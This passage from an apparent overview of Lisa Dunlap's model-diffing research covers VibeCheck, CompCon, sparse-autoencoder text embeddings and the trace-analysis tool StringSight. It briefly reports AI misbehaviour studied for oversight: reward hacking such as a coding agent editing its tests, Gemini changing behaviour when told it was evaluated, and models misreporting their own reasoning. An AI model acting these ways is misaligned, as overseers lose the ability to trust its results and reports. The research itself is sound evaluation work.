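| Captioning images | GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4V, 80% | 99.1% | 89.0% |

In the summaries, Cohere's Command X wrote proper introductions and conclusions and gave concrete examples, while TNLG v2 wrote choppy sentences. Summarising an article about a giant prehistoric "lobster", Command X compared the animal's length to the height of the sprinter Usain Bolt. In its last sentence, TNLG v2 wrote only that the animal was a "gentle giant".

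The maths experiment used only questions that both models had answered correctly, so correctness couldn't explain the preference for GPT-4o. Llama put its work under headings such as "Step 1" and explained even simple arithmetic at length. The judges preferred a formal tone and more mathematical notation, and disliked the over-explaining.

GPT-4V's captions told a story and described the mood of the scene, while Gemini's listed what was in the picture. To save money, the researchers compared the captions without the images. In one example, GPT-4V described a logo on a skateboarder's shirt and Gemini described a skull, and a judge can't tell which is right without seeing the photograph.

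### Does style explain the votes?

Some of the preference results are weaker than they look, because always picking the same model would have done about as well or better. In the maths experiment, always picking GPT-4o would have been right 76% of the time, against 72.8% for the vibes. Always picking Command X would have been right 71% of the time, against 61.4%. On the Arena's STEM prompts, always picking Llama's opponent would have been right about 56% of the time, only a point or so below VibeCheck. The vibes did clearly better than this baseline in two cases. Llama won half of all the Arena battles, so always picking one side would have been right 50% of the time, against 59.3% for VibeCheck. For captions the figures were 80% and 89.0%, but LLMs produced both the preferences and the vibe scores.

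A correlation between a style and votes also doesn't show that the style caused the votes. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge this, and give the example of a model that seems engaging because its answers are accurate and therefore clear. Similarly, an answer that comments on ethics may also refuse part of the request, and the user may be voting against the refusal. The ten vibes in the Llama experiment don't include length, which had by far the largest weight in the Arena's style control. Some of the apparent effect of formatting and examples may therefore be due to length.

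Researchers could settle this by rewriting answers to be funnier, for example, without changing their content, and seeing whether people's votes change. The paper mentions such experiments only as future work.

The judges are another weak point. VibeCheck needs so many judgements that it has to use cheap models. A single round with ten vibes, 839 battles, two judges and two orders takes 33,560 judgements. Dunlap and colleagues say these judges are often wrong, and show GPT-4o-mini incorrectly answering a question about the direction of a parabola. LLM judges can also favour their own outputs, and Llama-3-70B was both a judge and a contestant in the main experiment. The judges agreed least on the use of personal pronouns, with a kappa of 0.32, though a simple program could have counted these exactly.

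Kappa measures whether the two LLMs agree, but they could share a misunderstanding. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) found cases where telling a model to be, say, "enthusiastic" changed its writing in ways people wouldn't expect. Steinhardt was also an author of VibeCheck. The study is about writing rather than judging, but it is a reason to check a sample of vibe scores against people's.

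The paper lists further limitations. GPT-4o may miss relevant differences. If one model is much more accurate than the other, the vibes may mostly be about accuracy. Running VibeCheck again can produce different vibes and results. It also compares only two models at a time, though the researchers hoped to extend it to more. Dunlap left the list unchanged in her dissertation.

### Later research

Researchers now often call this kind of work model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers what changed between two versions of a file. Several other methods look for differences that benchmark scores don't show. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures models' personalities and found that the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o used more bold text and emojis than the version OpenAI offers to developers. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for narrow contexts in which one model outperforms another.

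VibeCheck's discovery stage has become a standard baseline for newer methods. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which became a chapter of Dunlap's dissertation, compared its method with an adapted version of this stage. That method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features that can be labelled in words. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared the SAE method with their own pipeline modelled on VibeCheck. They gave pairs of models 1,000 prompts from real users and tested the resulting descriptions of the models' differences on another 500.

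The two methods were about equally accurate, but described differences at different levels. When a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the VibeCheck-style pipeline produced the description "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The SAE method detected more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that make up a table. Kempf and colleagues confirmed by counting that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

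They also proposed measuring separately how often a difference appears and how often it points to the right model when it does. VibeCheck's separability score combines the two:

separability = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

VibeCheck's separability cut-off of 0.05 can remove descriptions of rare but serious behaviour. One of their test models, trained on risky financial advice, sometimes gave harmful answers. The description of this behaviour was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of prompts, so its separability would be 0.034 and VibeCheck would have removed it. The cut-off works for finding a model's general style, but anyone looking for dangerous behaviour would need to lower it.

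Another test model had been trained to assume that its user was a woman. Both methods missed this, because the assumption rarely showed in answers to those prompts. In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team counts VibeCheck among the closest earlier work, but warns that a fixed set of prompts can miss rare differences. Their AI agent instead writes its own prompts, compares the two models' answers and follows up on anything suspicious. It found, for example, that Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne". But like the other two methods, it missed the test model's assumption that its user was a woman.

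VibeCheck pools everyone's votes, so it describes what users prefer on average. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Habba and colleagues (2026) studied how individuals "vibe-test" models by trying them on their own tasks and judging the results themselves. In a survey of 51 people, nearly all of them technical users, 82% had done this and 86% had found a model that felt very different from its benchmark scores. The researchers also analysed 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums, videos and news sites. They concluded that people personalise both the prompts they try and the standards they judge by. VibeCheck can discover new standards, but it uses whatever prompts are in the data it is given.

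To see whether this changes the result, Itzhak and colleagues invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had a model rewrite coding problems to suit each of them. LLM judges then compared the answers from each user's point of view. For the beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons with the original problems. It won 77% with the personalised versions and 6% with neutrally reworded ones. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions unless the prompt made clear that a beginner was asking, whereas GPT-OSS-20B gave tutor-like explanations either way.

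The reversal is striking, but it involved no actual beginners. Six graduate students checked a sample of the judgements and agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time on the original problems. They did not check the comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B.

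## Newer tools, the dissertation and her views, 2025 to 2026

VibeCheck showed that the same trait could be associated with winning on writing prompts and losing on STEM prompts, but the researchers had chosen those two categories themselves. Dunlap's next method searches for the prompt categories as well as the traits. It compares two text-to-image models, and each finding describes a visual difference and the kind of prompts that produce it.

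### CompCon

*Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, Gonzalez et al., 2025) describes a method called CompCon, short for "Comparing Concepts". Dunlap was the first of six authors and did the work as an intern at Adobe Research. The paper appeared that year at ICCV, another leading computer vision conference.

Their main example compares two image generators, PixArt and SDXL-Lightning. When a prompt mentions strong emotions, PixArt often adds flames, for instance behind an opera singer, and SDXL-Lightning doesn't. CompCon finds the flames first and the emotions second:

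1. Both models draw three images for each of 50 prompts. GPT-4o looks at the images for a prompt in a grid, with one model's on the top row and the other's below, and lists what appears more in the top row.
2. CLIP checks each suggestion against the images for all the starting prompts. A prompt counts as "diverging" if the first model's images fit the phrase well enough, and fit it better than the second model's by a set margin. GPT-4o then merges near-duplicates such as "flames" and "fire".
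3. For each remaining attribute, GPT-4o reads 25 diverging prompts and 25 others, and describes what only the diverging ones have in common.
4. GPT-4o writes 25 new prompts that fit this description but don't refer to the attribute. Both models draw them, and the description's score is the share of new prompts that diverge. The new prompts then join the examples for the next round.

After several rounds, CompCon keeps the description with the highest score. If 15 of the 25 new prompts about strong emotions produced flames in only the first model's images, the score would be 0.6. Unlike VisDiff and VibeCheck, CompCon can test a guess on prompts written for that purpose. It still relies on CLIP to recognise the attribute. When comparing real models, the researchers set CLIP's thresholds by hand after looking at examples.

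Nobody knows every way two real models differ, so the team built a benchmark of 60 artificial differences. They gave a single model pairs of prompts that were identical except that one added an attribute, such as neon colours in a scene of a quiet lake at dawn. They also mixed in images from 200 random prompts with no planted difference. GPT-4o scored the answers on the same scale as in VisDiff's tests.

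CompCon's first guess at the attribute scored 0.60 on average, compared with 0.47 for VisDiff. With five guesses, the gap narrowed, with scores of 0.68 and 0.62. CompCon's descriptions of the prompts scored 0.59 after one round and 0.64 after five, so most of the benefit came from the first round. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because VisDiff used captions from a small model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, while CompCon gave the images directly to GPT-4o. The researchers report that CompCon also beat the alternatives when it used a small open model, which suggests that GPT-4o doesn't explain the whole gain.

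On real models, CompCon found that PixArt tends to draw wet streets for prompts about sadness and solitude, and that SDXL-Lightning draws circular mandala patterns for abstract, cosmic ones. It also found that PixArt shows more "decay" in abandoned places, but this was because SDXL-Lightning had trouble drawing anything run-down, even when the prompt called for it. CompCon can't distinguish a quirk in one model from a failure in the other, so someone has to look at the images.

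The team looked for social bias using 252 prompts from an earlier study of gender, such as "a woman who works as a baker". PixArt tended to draw older men for traditional professions. For jobs in media or communication, Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew African American people more often than the model it was compared with. CompCon found these differences in age and race even though the prompts varied only gender and profession. The results compare the models with each other, not with the people who do those jobs.

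### Labelling text with a sparse autoencoder

CompCon and VibeCheck both depend on what a language model finds in a small sample. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* instead starts from a fixed list of tens of thousands of features and checks every text for all of them. Nick Jiang and Xiaoqing Sun were equal first authors, and Dunlap was third, followed by Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda. Jiang and Sun did the research in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. The paper appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

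As a language model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, x. The SAE converts this into a much longer list, a, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The W and b terms are numbers that the SAE learns in training, and σ is a simple function applied to each entry. Training pushes the rebuilt list, x̂, to be close to x, but also penalises the SAE for having many active entries in a. Since the SAE can use only a few entries at a time, each entry, or feature, tends to represent something recognisable, such as mentions of dogs.

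A language model labels each feature only once, by reading ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't, then writing a short description of the difference. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, then reads each text to be analysed, and the researchers keep the highest value that each feature reaches in the text. The result is an embedding like CLIP's, except that each number has a label in words. Researchers usually use SAEs to study the model they are attached to, but here the reader can label text by any model or person.

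To compare two models, the researchers take each feature and subtract the share of one model's answers that contain it from the share of the other's. A language model then rewrites the labels of the top 200 features and condenses them into at most ten differences, which an LLM judge checks against the answers. Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. For example, when asked how many eggs had left "the basket" in a riddle about a carton, it replied that the riddle had never mentioned a basket. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, its answers to coding problems showed structured thinking 19 percentage points more often.

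Methods that used only language models needed two to eight times as many tokens as the SAE to find differences between models. The SAE saves the most tokens when there are many models to compare, because it can reuse the features of each answer, while the other methods have to process the answers again for every comparison. The SAE also found larger differences on average.

The researchers used the same approach to follow five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5. They gave each one 1,000 ordinary chat prompts and looked for features that became more common over the generations. Each new model gave more nuanced explanations, with more trade-offs or criticisms. From GPT-4.1 on, the models began ending their answers with personalised offers to say more. They also treated objects as people more often when playing a character. In a follow-up test with 185 role-play prompts, GPT-5 did this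 almost every time. An LLM judge confirmed these trends, though the answers alone can't show whether OpenAI intended them.

### "I hope it is correct"

The other case study went from training data to behaviour. Tulu-3 is a model that the Allen Institute for AI trained from Llama-3.1-8B on public data. The researchers took 10,000 of its training examples and looked for features of the prompts that went together with unexpected features of the answers. Their measure was normalised pointwise mutual information:

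NPMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of examples with feature i, and p(i, j) is the share with both features. The result is 1 if the two features always occur together and 0 if they do so only as often as chance predicts. The researchers ignored pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because those are bound to occur together.

The search linked maths, lists and LaTeX (code for typesetting formulas) in the prompts to expressions of hope in the answers. It found this link because a model following a formatting instruction had ended its answers to one set of maths problems with "I hope it is correct". A language model that searched the same data for correlations did not find this link.

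Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts to test whether Tulu-3 had learned to use the sentence. They varied the difficulty, the subject, the number of parts, the use of LaTeX and whether the problem involved a character. Tulu-3 did use the sentence, especially for problems with several parts and a character, and sometimes even for coding questions. Meta's own chat version of Llama-3.1-8B never used it.

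This is the clearest example in Dunlap's published work of tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. Retraining Tulu-3 without the sentence would be a stricter test, but it's hard to see where else such an odd habit could have come from. It was also an easy case, since anyone can search for an exact phrase once they know about it. A vaguer tendency, such as giving overconfident advice, would be harder to trace because it could come from many parts of the training data at once.

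The method can only find what the SAE has a feature for, which depends on the data it was trained on. This SAE came from the company Goodfire, which had removed many features related to harmful content, so it is a poor choice for finding dangerous behaviour. Goodfire's service also accepted at most 2,048 tokens at a time, far fewer than many AI agents produce in one task. SAEs are also prone to feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover, so counts of the general feature are too low. The method costs less than having a language model compare every answer, but more than using ordinary embeddings.

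### StringSight

StringSight is Dunlap's open-source tool for applying this kind of analysis to traces, the recorded text of what a model or agent did during a task. Its basic steps are close to VibeCheck's, but it can analyse one model by itself as well as compare two:

1. A language model reads each trace and writes down traits of the behaviour in it, such as "provides step-by-step reasoning".
2. The software converts these descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones.
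3. It counts how often each group occurs for each model, with confidence intervals and significance tests. If the user supplies scores for the traces, it also calculates which behaviours go with high or low scores.

The last step is meant to help developers find reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing what the developer wanted. Suppose a coding agent scores well whenever its program passes a set of tests. If a group labelled "edits the tests" had high scores, the developer would know the scoring was flawed. Users who know what they are looking for can give StringSight a fixed list of behaviours instead.

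StringSight's documentation explains how to use the tool but doesn't report how many real problems it finds or how often it raises false alarms. VibeCheck and the SAE method have been tested against known differences, so for now there is less reason to trust StringSight's findings without checking the traces.

StringSight was one of 15 projects in the first round of Slingshots, a programme that supports computer science researchers, according to the Laude Institute's *Introducing Slingshots // ONE* (2025). Dunlap is listed first on the project, followed by her advisers Darrell, Steinhardt and Gonzalez. The support can include money, computing power and help from engineers. In return, recipients promise to release their work in a usable form, such as open-source software or a startup.

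### Evaluation as the bottleneck

The dissertation brings together six earlier projects, from VisDiff to the SAE work, but has no chapter on StringSight. Dunlap argues that model development is now limited less by capability than by "our ability to measure and understand model behavior". She describes a cycle in which developers train a model, evaluate it, find its failures and improve it, and says benchmarks used to be good enough to keep this cycle going. She divides the problem into three layers, with two projects addressing each.

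A lower score on a metric doesn't show where a model fails or why. VisDiff and CompCon are meant to describe differences in words.

Researchers write benchmarks in advance, and users soon bring tasks the benchmarks don't cover, so a model can do well on every benchmark and still fail at what people want from it. Arena-Hard and VisionArena therefore start from real user requests.

Even when developers have the right data and suspect a problem, a large dataset takes too long to inspect by hand. VibeCheck and the SAE method automate some of the reading.

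The projects give good evidence that these problems exist and that software can help with them. They give less evidence that evaluation is developers' main obstacle. Showing that would require comparing how quickly teams improve a model with and without such tools, and most of Dunlap's experiments end when a difference is found. The main exception is VisionArena, where training on users' conversations produced a better model, although that experiment didn't use the tools for describing differences.

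Dunlap made much the same argument in her talk at the University of Washington on 6 March 2026. She adds in the abstract that developers need to know whether the signals they optimise reflect what users want, and that votes on Chatbot Arena are noisier and more dependent on style than they seem. One of the "surprising findings" she lists is that "Arena users tend to prefer less safe responses".

The abstract doesn't define "less safe". The closest result in VibeCheck is that users preferred fewer comments on ethics, which doesn't necessarily mean they wanted harmful answers. Even so, a company that trained a model only to win votes could end up weakening the model's safeguards.

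Her last documented position is at UC Berkeley. The biography for the talk describes her as a PhD student there, and the 2026 SAE paper lists Berkeley as her affiliation.

### What she proposes next

The dissertation ends with open problems for future work. The first is how to use evaluation during training. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Dunlap writes that these functions mostly stay the same throughout training while models find ways to hack them, and that developers often notice only when they read the traces afterwards. She suggests analysing traces during training to find where the reward is weak or the model is gaming it, and changing the reward function accordingly. In the talk's abstract, she connects this with "self-improving systems".

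She sees the difficulty as making the analysis reliable enough that developers are "actually fixing the reward and not just chasing a new artifact". She doesn't discuss another risk. If the reward changes whenever the analysis detects cheating, training may favour cheating that the analysis can't detect. A test of the idea would therefore need an independent method of detecting reward hacking, one that is never used in training.

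Second, she proposes measuring whether a new benchmark adds anything to existing ones. Developers keep adding benchmarks and new versions of old ones, but it's unclear whether these test new abilities or the same ones again. If two coding benchmarks put every model in the same order with the same gaps, developers learn very little from the second. The measures in the Arena-Hard paper don't detect this overlap, because two benchmarks could both separate models well and agree with human votes while testing the same thing.

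Dunlap suggests two approaches. One would analyze the benchmark's contents, for example by measuring how well the data compresses, without using any models' scores. The other would look for a small number of underlying abilities that explain most of the variation in scores across many benchmarks. This could show whether categories such as "instruction following" and "multi-step planning" are really distinct. The answer might depend on which models were included, though, because abilities that improve together in today's models might not do so in later ones.

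Dunlap's third idea is further from evaluation. She wants to train a language model to act as a database, so that people could ask for "movies featuring a strong sibling bond", which an ordinary database query can't handle. She has tried this on film databases, but reports only that a fine-tuned model had "non-zero accuracy" on questions it hadn't seen.

Her remaining proposal is about human oversight of agents that take many actions with little review. Dunlap writes that models are "often unreliable narrators of their own behavior", because their written reasoning can sound plausible without reflecting what they did or why, and that even if every trace were accurate, there would be far too many for people to read. She thinks her methods are a natural starting point for both problems. Automatic summaries could make traces easier to follow, and her techniques for comparing models could flag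 a trace that departs from expected behaviour.

The methods seem better suited to the second problem. A summary of misleading reasoning will probably be misleading too, unless it draws on the record of what the agent did, such as the commands it ran and the files it changed. The methods also haven't yet been tested on a task as demanding as flagging unusual traces. VisDiff, VibeCheck and the SAE comparisons mostly look for differences that are common across hundreds or thousands of examples, but for oversight, a single trace in which an agent deletes the wrong files may matter more than all the others.
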